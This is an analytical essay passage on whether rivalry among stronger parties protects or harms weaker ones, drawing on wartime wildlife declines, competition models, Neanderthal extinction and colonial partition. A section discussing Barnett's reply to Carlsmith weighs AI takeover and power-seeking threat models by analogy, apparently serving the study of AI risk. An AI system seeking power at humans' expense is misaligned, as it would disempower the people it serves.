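The gorilla surveys leave it unclear whether rivalry increased the killing or only failed to prevent it. Elephants in the Okapi Faunal Reserve, also in eastern Congo, provide better evidence. In *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory*, Beyers, Hart and colleagues (2011) compared surveys made along the same lines just before and just after the war. The density of elephant dung fell by 48%. This corresponds to a loss of about 3,150 out of 6,400 elephants, although the conversion relies partly on dung rates measured elsewhere.

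Armed groups competed for anything they could extract quickly and sell, including gold, diamonds, ivory and meat. They fed their fighters elephant meat and used the money from sales to take over more resources. In 2002 alone, an estimated 6.5 tonnes of ivory left the reserve and its surroundings. The worst killing came between 2002 and 2004, when rebel militias clashed in areas with many elephants. The timing suggests that rivalry increased the killing. A militia that spared the elephants in its area would have had less money and food for its fighters, while its enemies kept killing elephants elsewhere.

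Human influences such as nearby towns and clearings explained 17% of the variation in elephant density across the reserve before the war and 70% afterwards. The surviving elephants were concentrated around the reserve's headquarters, where rangers had maintained some protection. The national army then helped the parks authority regain control of the reserve, and there was no recorded elephant poaching in 2006. By 2009 poaching had picked up again, this time led by the army.

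### Conflict and decline across Africa

Congo might be unusual. In *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, Daskin and Pringle report a much broader analysis from 2018. It covered 253 populations of large plant-eating mammals, from 36 species, in 126 protected areas in 19 African countries between 1946 and 2010. For each population they estimated a yearly growth factor, where 1 means that numbers are steady and 0.95 means that the population shrinks by 5% a year. They then compared these trends with how often each area had seen armed conflict.

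Wildlife populations were stable on average in areas at peace. One year of conflict every two to five decades was enough to push the average below replacement, and almost every population declined in the areas with the most frequent conflict. Conflict frequency predicted population trends better than any other factor tested, including drought, the size of the protected area, mineral deposits and several measures of governance.

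The number of people killed in the fighting had no significant effect on wildlife. This may be because unrestrained hunting does more of the damage than bombs and bullets, and a small conflict can drive rangers out of a park as effectively as a large one. Populations rarely died out completely, so many could recover once the fighting stopped.

The sample included no apes, and researchers have few reliable counts of any large mammal from the Congo Basin. Apes breed more slowly than most antelopes, so the same losses should set them back further. The analysis offers little direct support for this, however, because large species, which generally breed more slowly, did not do significantly worse than small ones.

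A correlation also can't establish that war caused the declines, because conflict may be more common in places where wildlife was already in trouble for reasons that Daskin and Pringle did not measure. But the premise is only that conflict does not reliably protect the weaker side, and widespread declines in conflict areas support that whatever their cause. War may still have slowed some declines that would have been faster in peacetime.

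The evidence on forests has a similar weakness. Daskin and Pringle cite a study of the whole tropics which found that, from 1992 to 2015, forest disappeared two to four times as fast in conflict areas as in peaceful ones. The study did not control for how many people lived in each area or how easily they could reach the forest.

### How a war reaches the animals

Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues (2016), in *War and wildlife*, reviewed 144 case studies from around the world and sorted the effects that researchers described into 24 pathways from armed conflict to wildlife. These are some of the most relevant:

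| What changed during the conflict | Effect on wildlife | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities became less able to enforce the law | Harmful | 67 |
| Displaced people gathered wood and other resources | Harmful | 42 |
| People avoided the conflict area | Helpful | 35 |
| Displaced people hunted for food | Harmful | 34 |
| Mining, logging and similar industries expanded | Harmful | 33 |
| Guns became easier to get | Harmful | 29 |
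| Fighters ate wild animals | Harmful | 27 |
| Armed groups sold ivory and other products to fund the war | Harmful | 19 |
| Mining, logging and similar industries declined | Helpful | 18 |
| Guns became harder to get | Helpful | 4 |

The counts show how often researchers mentioned each pathway, not how much it mattered. Few of the studies tested cause and effect, and Gaynor and colleagues accepted anecdotes as well as data. Even so, at least one harmful pathway appears in 94% of the cases and a helpful one in only 33%. Researchers most often cited harms from the breakdown of institutions and the movement of people, and less often cited harms from battle.

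War often affects wildlife in several ways at once. Braga-Pereira, Peres and colleagues (2020), in *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, asked local people around Quiçama National Park what had happened to its animals during Angola's civil war (1975–2002). Everyone mentioned the spread of automatic rifles, and 70% mentioned that the park had lost its budget for patrols against poachers. By their account, 20 of 26 mammal species became scarcer during the war, with the largest animals declining the most. Most of the large species had still not recovered more than a decade later, partly because people had kept their guns. These accounts rely on memories going back up to forty years, and hardly any wartime surveys exist to check them against.

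Weak enforcement can't explain every wartime increase in hunting. Gaynor and colleagues cite a study of Garamba National Park, in north-eastern Congo, which found that bushmeat hunting increased during a conflict even though patrols continued throughout. Even when guards keep patrolling, there can be too few of them, or the hunters can be better armed.

Some armed groups have also used animals against their human opponents. In 2007, rebels in Congo's Virunga National Park threatened to kill gorillas if officials retaliated against their advance. Charcoal producers controlled by local militias killed mountain gorillas there to try to break up the park. Other combatants have promised to protect rare animals to win sympathy abroad, as one rebel army did with the northern white rhino. Gaynor and colleagues count 11 cases of political killing and six of political protection. So rivals sometimes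 compete by treating a weaker party well, but only when an audience they care about wants them to.

### When fighting keeps people out

Thirty-five cases of people avoiding a conflict area are too many to dismiss. The best known is the Demilitarized Zone between North and South Korea, which has been almost empty of people since 1953 and is home to white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and Amur goral (wild relatives of goats). During Zimbabwe's war of the 1970s, elephants reportedly multiplied because the bush was too dangerous even for ivory poachers. There were eventually so many elephants that they destroyed woodland other species needed. In Nepal, animals in public forests seem to have recovered after the government and its Maoist opponents each confiscated guns from local people, though neither side did this for the animals.

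An older example comes from the journals of Meriwether Lewis and William Clark, who crossed the American West in 1805 and 1806. Their party killed plenty of big game in central and eastern Montana but little in western Montana, central Idaho and south-eastern Washington. In 1999 Paul Martin and Christine Szuter attributed the difference to human hunters, arguing that game flourished in war zones between hostile Native American nations, where hunting was dangerous, and was scarce where people could hunt safely.

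Lyman and Wolverton (2002), in *The Late Prehistoric–Early Historic Game Sink in the Northwestern United States*, agree that hunting affected the distribution of bison but consider habitat, climate and the history of the species important too. Archaeological finds from eastern Washington show that people hunted large hoofed animals there for 10,000 years. These animals became scarcer relative to small mammals when the climate changed, and bison were abundant only during a cooler, wetter period. Lyman and Wolverton also argue that ranching there did not succeed consistently until ranchers began to provide extra feed, whereas Martin and Szuter had cited 19th-century livestock raised without it as evidence that the land could have supported large herds. This criticism mostly concerns why game was scarce in Washington and leaves open the question relevant here, whether fear of enemies protected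 the herds in Montana.

Dudley, Ginsberg and colleagues (2002) argue in *Effects of war and civil strife on wildlife and wildlife habitats* that no man's land often protected wildlife in the past, but that this effect has largely disappeared from modern wars because of the scale, intensity and technology of the fighting. Most of the modern refuges they found reported were military security areas some way from any battlefield. Gaynor and colleagues' later count suggests that Dudley and colleagues overstated the decline, since the effect appears often in studies from Asia and Latin America. Dudley and colleagues' distinction between battlefields and closed areas still helps explain why Korea and Congo turned out so differently.

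In Korea, two disciplined armies keep nearly everyone out of the Demilitarized Zone, and neither needs anything from it. They are enemies, but the zone depends more on both sides following the armistice they signed than on open hostility. In eastern Congo, the armed men were in the forest themselves. Danger could deter an unarmed farmer or a logging company, but a militia that controlled a mine had already accepted the risk and had to feed its fighters.

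Rivalry therefore protects the weaker side when it keeps everyone, including the rivals, out of an area. It does harm when the rivals can sustain the fight by using resources the weaker side depends on, or when the fighting drives away the people who were restraining others. Both can happen in one war. During Colombia's long conflict, militias required people to leave up to 30% of the forest standing because it hid fighters, coca fields and arms shipments. Farmers cleared land elsewhere, and the country lost forest overall.

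The forests lost this protection after the Colombian government and the largest guerrilla movement reached a peace accord. Fires inside protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600% between 2017 and 2018. Some of the clearing resulted from the accord itself, which granted land in these forests for farming, business and the return of displaced families.

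## Why crowding out needs no agreement and restraint often does

In both Colombia and eastern Congo, what was left for the weaker side depended on how much people took from the land in total and whether those taking it had any reason to stop. Neither peace nor hostility among the strong determines the outcome by itself. This explanation isn't specific to elephants or forests, so the same pattern should appear with quite different populations.

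### Harm that falls on someone else

A logging company that fells a hectare of forest pays for fuel, wages and a permit, and earns the price of the timber. It doesn't compensate the orangutans for the fruit trees they lose. If it had to, it would probably leave some hectares standing. The orangutans' loss is an external cost, so the company can ignore it when deciding where to cut.

Holding back may also achieve very little. Economists call a resource open access when nobody can keep others from taking it, as with the duikers in an unguarded forest. If a hunter lets one go so that it can breed, the next hunter will probably shoot it.

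External costs can exist without open access. A landowner with sole control of a marsh may still drain it, because he does not bear the harm to the frogs. Open access can also harm the people who use the resource. When fishing crews share a bay, each extra tonne one crew catches leaves less for every crew, including that one. The crews therefore have a reason to agree on a quota, and fishing communities have often managed to keep one.

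A quota that gives the crews their largest steady catch may still leave too little for the seabirds that eat the same fish, and that shortage would not hurt any crew. Displaced populations are usually in the same position as the birds. Rivals who are ruining a resource for one another mainly need a way to trust one another, but if a third party bears the loss, they also need a reason to care about that.

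### Rivals and a weaker side in numbers

Ecologists often describe competition between populations with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. Suppose that n rivals of equal ability live alongside one weaker population. A rival's size could be its number of people or its hectares of farmland. It changes over time t as follows:

dNᵢ/dt = r × Nᵢ × (1 − (Nᵢ + b × Oᵢ) / K)

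Here Nᵢ is the size of rival i, and Oᵢ is the combined size of the other rivals. K is the carrying capacity, the size a rival would reach without competitors, and r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room. The number b measures how strongly rivals limit one another. If b is 0.5, ten hectares held by a competitor limit a rival as much as five more hectares of its own.

Growth stops when the outer bracket reaches zero. Since the rivals are alike, they all stop at the same size N, where N + (n − 1)bN = K. This gives:

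N = K / (1 + (n − 1)b)

For two rivals, the formula is K / (1 + b). Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) derive it for two identical human species in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*.

The weaker population has a carrying capacity of its own, Kw, and the number a measures how much room each unit of the rivals' size takes from it. It settles at:

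W = Kw − a × (total size of the rivals)

If the result is negative, W is zero and the weaker population is gone. This assumes, for simplicity, that the weaker population doesn't hold the rivals back, which is roughly true of gorillas' effect on miners.

This example uses the invented values K = Kw = 100, b = 0.5 and a = 0.8. Different values can change the result.

| Situation | Total size of the rivals | Left for the weaker side (W) |
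|---|---|---|
| One rival | 100 | 20 |
| Two rivals | 133 | 0 |
| Three rivals | 150 | 0 |
| Three rivals, one of which abstains | 133 | 0 |
| Three rivals that agree to cap their total at 50 | 50 | 60 |
| The same agreement after one rival breaks it | 117 | 7 |
| Three rivals whose fighting cuts K to 60 for each | 90 | 28 |

A single rival grows to 100 and takes up 80 of the weaker side's capacity of 100, leaving 20. Two rivals hold each other back, so each reaches only 67, but their total of 133 would take up 107, more than the weaker side's entire capacity. With three rivals, each reaches only 50, but the total rises to 150. Adding rivals therefore leaves both the weaker side and each existing rival worse off. The equations give the rivals no policy toward the weaker side and no knowledge of one another's plans.

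The weaker side survives only while the rivals' total stays below Kw / a, which here is 125. One rival's restraint does little because the others grow in response. When one of the three abstains, it gives up 50, but the other two grow by about 17 each, replacing two thirds of that reduction and keeping the total above the limit, at about 133. If a second rival also abstains, the third doubles in size to 100, and the weaker side gets 20. The two abstainers have together given up 100. If all three had shared that reduction, each shrinking from 50 to about 17, the weaker side would have had 60.

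An agreement to share a cap is fragile, though. If one rival breaks the cap while the other two keep to it, that rival grows from its agreed size of 17 to 83, and the weaker side falls from 60 to about 7. Parties to agreements limiting AI would be similarly tempted to break them.

In the model, fighting between the rivals can help the weaker side, as it did in the war refuges. When it cuts each rival's capacity to 60, their total falls to 90 and the weaker side keeps 28, more than it would under an uncapped peace. But for the weaker side to keep anything, the fighting has to cut each rival's capacity by more than a sixth and leave intact whatever the weaker side lives on. Militias that feed on elephants fail the second condition. If the same war also reduced Kw from 100 to 70, the weaker side would be back at zero.

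### When the result changes

Extra rivals hurt the weaker side here only because b is below 1, meaning that the rivals want partly different things. Loggers, miners and hunters in one forest are a good example, since a mine doesn't use up the duikers. If all the rivals wanted the same thing, b would be 1, and any number of them would total 100 and leave 20, so dividing the stronger side would make no difference. At b = 0.5, the total rises toward 200 as more rivals join.

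The value of a matters even more. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion* is a genetic study of Europe's first farmers and the hunter-gatherers they met. Its model needed a competition coefficient of only about 20% to reproduce the long period in which both groups lived in central Europe, as if they had a fifth of their resources in common. The farmers may at first have settled land that hunter-gatherers weren't using. With a = 0.2 in the example above, three uncapped rivals would leave the weaker side 70 out of 100. A weaker population can therefore live beside several stronger ones for a long time if they use mostly different resources, but rivals with a total size of 500 would still reduce it to zero.

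Carrying capacities also change. A single rival whose K reaches 125 can eliminate the weaker side alone, so growth by one strong actor can matter more than the number of actors or how they get on. The weaker side's own capacity also matters. According to *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe*, the abundance of grazing animals affected how Neanderthals and modern humans coexisted.

Finally, suppose the three rivals merge into one bloc. The bloc could hold itself to 50 without negotiating with anyone, which is an advantage for the weaker side. It could also keep all 150, or use its new strength to take more. The equations don't determine which it would choose, because that depends on what the bloc wants.

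### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals are a harder test of the mechanism than apes, because they were much closer to being equals of the people who replaced them. They had lived in Europe for at least 300,000 years when modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago, and they disappeared within roughly 5,000 years. Their brains were about the same size as ours. Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) describes an attempt to explain their disappearance without assuming they were less intelligent.

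*An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) adds a variable for culture to the Lotka–Volterra model. This variable could stand for the number or quality of a population's tools. Larger populations are more likely to innovate, and innovations raise the number of people the land can support. Two groups with the same learning ability can therefore end up in different states, one large and inventive and the other small with simpler tools. A small group of newcomers with more developed culture can push out a larger resident group. In the model, this is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, plausibly because the losing side then has less time to catch up.

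Suppose, in the later model by Wakano and colleagues, that the land supports 60 people per district with the simpler culture and 100 with the richer one. The Neanderthals die out if b is above the ratio of these capacities, 0.6. They would therefore disappear if b were 0.7, but at 0.5 the two species can live side by side, with about 13 Neanderthals and 93 modern humans in each district.

In both cases b is below 1, so each modern human takes more room from other modern humans than from the Neanderthals they are displacing. Modern humans also spread without coordinating their movements. In Wakano and colleagues' model, people move at random between neighbouring districts, and waves of modern humans still advance across the map. The first wave is thin, and a denser one sometimes follows when the newcomers' culture has advanced beyond the Neanderthals'.

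Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, give neither species an advantage. They start with Neanderthal bands in Europe and modern bands in Africa. At each step one band dies out, and a copy of another band from the same region, chosen at random regardless of species, takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa is among the candidates for a place in Europe. The numbers drift by chance. If the modern bands in Europe die out, more arrive later, but if the Neanderthals die out, no more arrive. As long as migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals are bound to disappear eventually, even if very few migrants come.

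Migration in both directions makes the outcome uncertain, but the more numerous species still has a large advantage. With ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe, a Neanderthal band would have had to be 100 times as likely to migrate as a modern human band for the two species to have equal chances.

The process is slow, so Kolodny and Feldman checked it against the archaeological record, using an overlap of about 12,000 years across Europe and the Levant. For a population of 5,000 people in bands of 50, chance alone could account for the replacement if a territory changed hands at least once in about 500 years on average. In another version, where only neighbouring bands could take over an empty territory, almost all the turnover was within a species. With room for 500 bands, one species replaced the other in only about 2% of replacements.

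Kolodny and Feldman offer the model as a baseline that explanations based on superiority have to beat, and they don't believe that the two species were identical. The modern bands' only advantage is a steady supply of newcomers, which makes the model an odd example of a stronger side. But it shows how little one has to assume to get a complete replacement, because the bands have no plan and don't even prefer their own species.

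Researchers still dispute why the Neanderthals died out. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, argue that the Neanderthals might have died out without competition from modern humans, because there were so few of them. (Allee effects are the difficulties that individuals have in small populations, such as finding a mate.) If so, their extinction wasn't displacement, because no other population caused it.

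More recent evidence challenges the inbreeding part of that account, at least in one region. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports a study of DNA from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. The study found almost no mating between close relatives, although the species was about to disappear.

Two other recent works disagree about how much modern humans contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* finds that the two species preferred slightly different habitats, and suggests that competition for resources may not have been the main cause, though modern humans perhaps played a more active role in Western Europe. In the simulations in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, changes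 in what the land could support didn't explain the extinction across the continent, but the arrival of modern humans made it more likely, even though they again had no built-in advantage.

In those simulations, contact between groups of the same species kept both species more stable. A study led by the University of Cantabria reached similar conclusions, according to ABC Color's *Un estudio vincula la expansión del Homo sapiens con la desaparición neandertal* (2026). Such contact lets a group in difficulty draw on its neighbours, but it doesn't amount to a joint policy toward the other species.

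The Neanderthals are weaker evidence than the apes that one population displaced another, because nobody can be sure why the Neanderthals disappeared. But several independent explanations give modern humans a part in the disappearance, and none of them involves modern humans acting as a bloc.

### Barnett's reply

The Neanderthals have already come up in the debate about AI, in the comments on Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, had explained why he worries less than most about an AI takeover. He argued that if powerful agents with different values always had good reason to overthrow one another, history would contain far more violent takeovers than it does. For example, he doesn't fully share the values of most people on Earth, but they haven't violently disempowered him.

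Another commenter answered that the same reasoning would have predicted the Neanderthals' survival. Violence was dangerous for early modern humans, and peaceful trade might have been safer. No single human controlled the others, and they probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals still died out, largely because of what these humans did.

Barnett replied that this shows only that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. He accepts that but rejects the much stronger claim, which he considers popular among people worried about AI, that a more intelligent population will *by default* develop aims that lead to the other's extinction unless the two share the same values. He added that the weaker claim supports fewer concrete policies. He also thinks the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent is rather weak.

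He is right that one extinction, particularly one whose cause is uncertain, can't establish what happens by default. The competition model can't establish it either. In that model, a weaker population is displaced when the stronger actors' combined demand on its resources exceeds what it has and nothing else makes them stop. Whether that condition usually holds depends on the particular populations. The claim that people *could* lose their power to uncoordinated rivals requires only that the condition can hold for people.

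Barnett doubts that Neanderthals were less intelligent than the people who replaced them, which makes them a poor example of cleverer beings defeating less clever ones. But if they were equally intelligent, their extinction shows that matching one's competitors in intelligence does not guarantee survival. His evidence from daily life concerns people who can trade, vote and go to court, so it bears on whether bargaining protects the weaker side. The apes and the Neanderthals provide little evidence on that question.

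### How mountain gorillas recovered

Mountain gorillas show what it can take for people to hold back. They live in the Virunga Massif, a range of volcanoes where the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwanda and Uganda meet, and in Uganda's Bwindi forest, which continues into the Sarambwe reserve on the Congolese side of the border. In the 1980s there were fewer than 620.

Bittel (2018), in *Mountain gorillas are the only great apes increasing in number*, reported that the Virunga population of mountain gorillas had grown from 480 in 2010 to 604 by June 2016, nearly 4% a year. The Bwindi count rose from 400 in 2011 to 459 in 2018. Virunga National Park's *Recent survey shows continued growth* puts the combined total at 1,063. A new count in Bwindi began in May 2025, according to the International Gorilla Conservation Programme's *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched* (2025).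 The results aren't out yet, but Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) quotes a Ugandan wildlife official as saying that preliminary data show further growth.

The individual counts may be wrong. In *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*, Guschanski welcomed the 2018 figures but warned that they might not be accurate. Still, the rise since the 1980s is large enough that few people doubt the recovery.

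Senckenberg credits decades of law enforcement, veterinary care, work with local communities and cooperation across the borders. The cooperation matters because gorillas move between countries. If Rwanda guarded its slopes perfectly while hunters set snares freely on the Congolese side, it would still lose animals that wandered across. The three countries' authorities work together through the Greater Virunga Transboundary Collaboration, which also organises the censuses. This is the nearest real equivalent to the cap in the model, because all the governments with access to the same animals protect them together.

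Tourism gave people living near the gorillas a financial reason to protect them. Visitors pay to track the gorillas, and villages near the parks receive a share of the money, which they can invest in their own projects. The Observer's *Gorilla tourism quietly rebuilding communities around Bwindi* (2026) describes steady income, jobs and infrastructure around the Ugandan parks. A poacher who kills a gorilla now also harms his neighbours' livelihoods, so part of the loss is no longer external to the community, and his neighbours have a reason to report him.

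Protection paid for in this way also exposes the animals to human diseases carried by visitors, which the Ugandan official counts among the biggest threats to them. A guide who lets his clients come too close may earn a bigger tip, while the risk of an outbreak falls on the gorillas and on everyone else whose income depends on them. An assessment of gorilla tourism in Uganda and Rwanda, based on 250 respondents and covered in allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026), found gaps in the enforcement of visitor rules and in coordination among the organisations involved.

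The gorillas have also recovered only within the land that people left them. Bwindi's gorilla population is growing but its forest is not, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park* (2026). Mountain gorillas score 25% on the IUCN's new recovery measure, which rates how close a species is to being viable and playing its ecological role across its historical range. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly reverse if protection stopped. Restraint has to continue every year because a few bad years of hunting can undo decades of growth.

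### When one protector is enough

One party can impose restraint without an agreement if it can keep the others out. By the middle of the 19th century, hunters had killed nearly all the Alpine ibex, a wild mountain goat, and the last hundred or so lived around the Gran Paradiso massif in north-western Italy. In 1856 King Victor Emmanuel II made the area a royal hunting reserve. He wanted the ibex for himself, and his guards kept other hunters out. The Alpine ibex alive today descend from that herd.

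Smaller groups can sometimes do the same, as the guards at Tshivanga did. Local communities manage the Oku Community Reserve and the Nkuba Conservation Area, two of the places in eastern Congo where Grauer's gorilla numbers held fairly steady through the turmoil.

These protectors did more than abstain. In the model, a rival that abstains leaves its share to the others. If it instead closes off an area that can support 30 of the weaker population and keeps everyone else out, those 30 can survive however many rivals are outside. The protector must be strong enough to hold the area and willing to keep paying for guards. It also decides who counts as an intruder. When Uganda made Bwindi a national park in 1991, it evicted the Batwa, who had lived in the forest and depended on it for their livelihood.

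Harm can therefore take only one actor, while restraint can require all of them. Suppose ten actors can reach the last herd of some animal, any one of them could destroy it, and each has a 90% chance of leaving it alone. If their choices are independent, the chance that all ten leave it alone is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a single owner of the same character, the chance would be 90%.

When one willing protector is enough, the weaker side is better off if the stronger side is divided. If each of the ten owners independently has a 10% chance of becoming that protector, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, compared with 10% for a single owner. The advantage is smaller if all ten are under the same competitive pressure, because their choices are then no longer independent. The protector must also be able to keep the others away.

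Père David's deer, a Chinese species, survived in this way. By the 19th century the only known herd lived in the emperor's walled hunting park near Beijing. Floods and then hungry soldiers destroyed it between 1895 and 1900, but several European zoos already had a few of the deer. The Duke of Bedford gathered the last 18 at his estate in England, where they bred. Some of their descendants returned to China in 1985.

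## Peoples caught between rival powers

Unlike Père David's deer, which had no say in who rescued them, a human society can seek a protector and threaten to side with that protector's enemy. Some societies that faced several stronger, mutually hostile powers lost nearly everything, while others benefited from the rivalry for decades.

### The partition of Africa

As late as the 1870s, Europeans held little of Africa beyond coastal trading posts. Their agents often asked for money to expand inland, but officials at home didn't want to pay for governing large territories of uncertain value. According to *Endogenous Colonial Borders* (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, 2024), this changed in the early 1880s because the major powers began to fear that their rivals would shut them out. European states claimed 22% of the land more than 300 km from the coast in 1887 and 90% by 1902. Rivalry seems to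 have set off the partition rather than slowed it.

Delegates from fourteen states met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. They settled the borders of only one colony, the Congo Free State, which belonged to King Leopold II of Belgium, although people often suppose that they divided up the whole continent. Governments later revised most of those borders. The *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885* required a signatory that took new land on the African coast to notify the other signatories, so that they could assert any claims of their own. It did not require anyone to notify the people who lived there, although the signatories promised to watch over the "preservation of the native tribes" in the Congo region.

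No African took part in the Berlin West Africa Conference. The organisers didn't even invite Zanzibar, though all the important European states acknowledged its full sovereignty (Craven, *Between law and history*, 2015). The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* describes the outcome as a framework for dividing Africa with as little violent conflict as possible among the colonial powers. Africans could see what was happening, and in February 1885 the *Lagos Observer* suggested that there had never been a bigger robbery (African Arguments, *A robbery on so large a scale*, 2024).

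Scholars disagree about how much the conference mattered. The historian Sybil Crowe thought its rules nearly empty, since they covered only the coasts, which Europeans had mostly taken already, and asked for little more than a notice after the event. The legal scholar Antony Anghie considers it decisive because it treated African claims to sovereignty as if they didn't exist. Craven argues that the attempt to keep central Africa open to everyone's trade itself brought colonial rule there. He also points out that the prospect of a conference encouraged governments to extend their claims beforehand. Germany proclaimed protectorates over Togoland and Cameroon in July 1884. (In a protectorate the local ruler usually stays in place, but a foreign power controls relations with other countries.)

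A power that signed a recognised treaty with an African ruler gained a claim to that ruler's whole domain. This rule, which emerged in practice, did more than any other to divide the interior. British agents signed about one such treaty a year between 1808 and 1883, but 59 a year over the next decade. European governments then agreed with one another on the boundaries between their claims.

African rulers had some influence on this process, because Europeans needed to know how far each kingdom extended. Paine and colleagues find that older political frontiers, mostly those of African states, directly affected 66 of the continent's 107 colonial borders. In the 1890s, for example, German officials pressed to move the boundary of German East Africa west to Lake Kivu, arguing that the kingdom of Rwanda reached that far. Rwanda was not cut in two, but it became part of a German colony.

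Evidence from a local ruler could decide which empire got a district, but it rarely kept every empire out. A ruler who signed a treaty to gain a protector also gave that protector the document that other Europeans accepted as proof of its claim. Rival powers then had less reason to offer the ruler anything.

### China's treaty ports

Qing officials in China knew that their enemies were rivals, and an old Chinese maxim advised using barbarians to control barbarians. But the foreign powers used treaty clauses to share what each gained. After losing the First Opium War, China ceded Hong Kong to Britain in 1842 and opened five ports to British trade. A year later Britain obtained a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitled it to any privilege that China later granted to another country. The United States and France obtained similar clauses in 1844.

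These clauses weakened China's best means of bargaining. A government that wants one power's help against another has to offer it something the other won't get, and China could no longer do this with trading rights. Each power could also benefit from pressure that its competitors applied. Britain and France went further in a declaration of January 1896. *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, in which the American ambassador in Paris forwarded the text to Washington, reports that they agreed to share all privileges that either obtained in Yunnan and Sichuan, and to use their influence with the Chinese government to that end.

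China sometimes got help from its enemies' rivals, but those rivals later made their own demands. When Japan defeated China in 1895 and took the Liaodong Peninsula, Russia, France and Germany made Japan give it back. Three years later Russia forced China to lease it the tip of the same peninsula. Germany, Britain and France took leases on other parts of the coast at about the same time. In 1900 eight powers sent troops together to put down the Boxer uprising against foreigners.

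Still, no power made China a colony. Rivalry among the powers probably helped prevent this, since none would have let another take the whole country, though China's size alone would have made conquest very expensive. The Qing government was partly disempowered without being conquered. It kept most of its territory but lost control of its tariffs and several ports, and lost jurisdiction over many of the foreigners living in China.

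### The Haudenosaunee between Britain and France

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a confederacy of nations in what is now New York State, between French Canada to the north and British colonies to the south and east. In the 1690s they fought on the English side but received little help and suffered badly. In 1701 more than thirty nations made peace at Montréal. According to the Canadian Museum of History, former enemies agreed to settle disputes through diplomacy, and the Haudenosaunee promised to stay neutral.

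Neutrality became valuable when Britain and France went to war again in the 1750s. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Treaties of Peace and Neutrality (1701-1760)* explains that France had few soldiers in North America, so it depended on Indigenous warriors. Britain wanted the Haudenosaunee as allies, or at least neutral.

*Iroquoia*, a history of Haudenosaunee life published in 2025, shows how the Seneca, the westernmost nation, used the rivalry between Britain and France. They had about 1,000 fighting men and could trade with the French at Fort Niagara. In 1756 William Johnson, who managed British relations with the confederacy, had a fort built for the eastern Seneca and sent them corn, hoping for soldiers in return, but the men stayed at home. In December 1757 Seneca leaders also asked him for a blacksmith and a trader, saying they had plenty of furs to sell because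 their young men hadn't been to war. Johnson was suspicious, but his superior, Lord Loudoun, told him to send a smith and various goods, excluding guns.

The Mohawk and Oneida, farther east, lived along the British supply route and had fewer options. They earned money as scouts and fighters, but British troops cut down the woods where they hunted deer, dammed the rivers and banned their fish traps. Army livestock ate the corn that Haudenosaunee women grew. When frost ruined the Oneida harvest in 1758, Johnson made further food aid depend on military service. As in the Congo wars, an army fighting someone else used up what local people lived on.

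Britain captured Fort Niagara and Québec in 1759 and Montréal in 1760. According to *Iroquoia*, Haudenosaunee men then lost the leverage that had earned them cash and provisions. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, also wanted to restrict their supply of weapons and ammunition.

In late August 1760, as three British armies closed in on Montréal, the Seven Nations of the St. Lawrence valley, Indigenous allies of France, agreed to withdraw more than 800 warriors from the French side. The terms they settled with Johnson included keeping their lands. They bargained just in time, because Montréal surrendered nine days after the first agreement, and by then they would have had no support left to withdraw.

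The American Revolution again gave the Haudenosaunee two rival powers to choose between, but it also split the confederacy. Most of the Oneida and Tuscarora sided with the Americans, and most of the others with Britain. In the peace treaty of 1783, Britain handed the United States its claims to a vast area south of the Great Lakes, including Haudenosaunee land. The treaty didn't mention the Indigenous nations, not even those that had fought for Britain.

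### Siam as a buffer

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and Malaya and French Indochina. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) uses British and French archives to reconstruct how it stayed independent. In 1892, when France wanted Siamese land east of the Mekong, Siam's diplomats asked Britain for a mild form of protectorate. They then offered to cede no territory without British approval if Britain would defend them. The foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, refused both requests, partly because he feared the French reaction. His officials advised the Siamese to give France the land and save the rest. When French gunboats reached Bangkok in July 1893, Rosebery made clear that Britain would not help defend the city.

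Rosebery acted only when he thought France was about to take Siem Reap and Battambang, two provinces close enough to Bangkok to threaten British interests. British merchants handled nearly all of Siam's foreign trade, and he didn't want another great military power on the frontier of British India. He threatened war, and France left the provinces alone for the time being.

The Siamese also tried to make Britain afraid of losing them. In July 1894 a British diplomat in Bangkok reported rumours that Prince Svasti, a Siamese envoy in Europe, was negotiating for a French protectorate. The British government probably suspected that the Siamese foreign ministry had been feeding this diplomat alarming stories, but the rumour still worried the new foreign secretary, Lord Kimberley, enough that he reconsidered British policy. In 1895 he had 130 Gurkhas occupy a disputed town on the upper Mekong, intending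 to withdraw them in return for a joint guarantee of Siam's independence.

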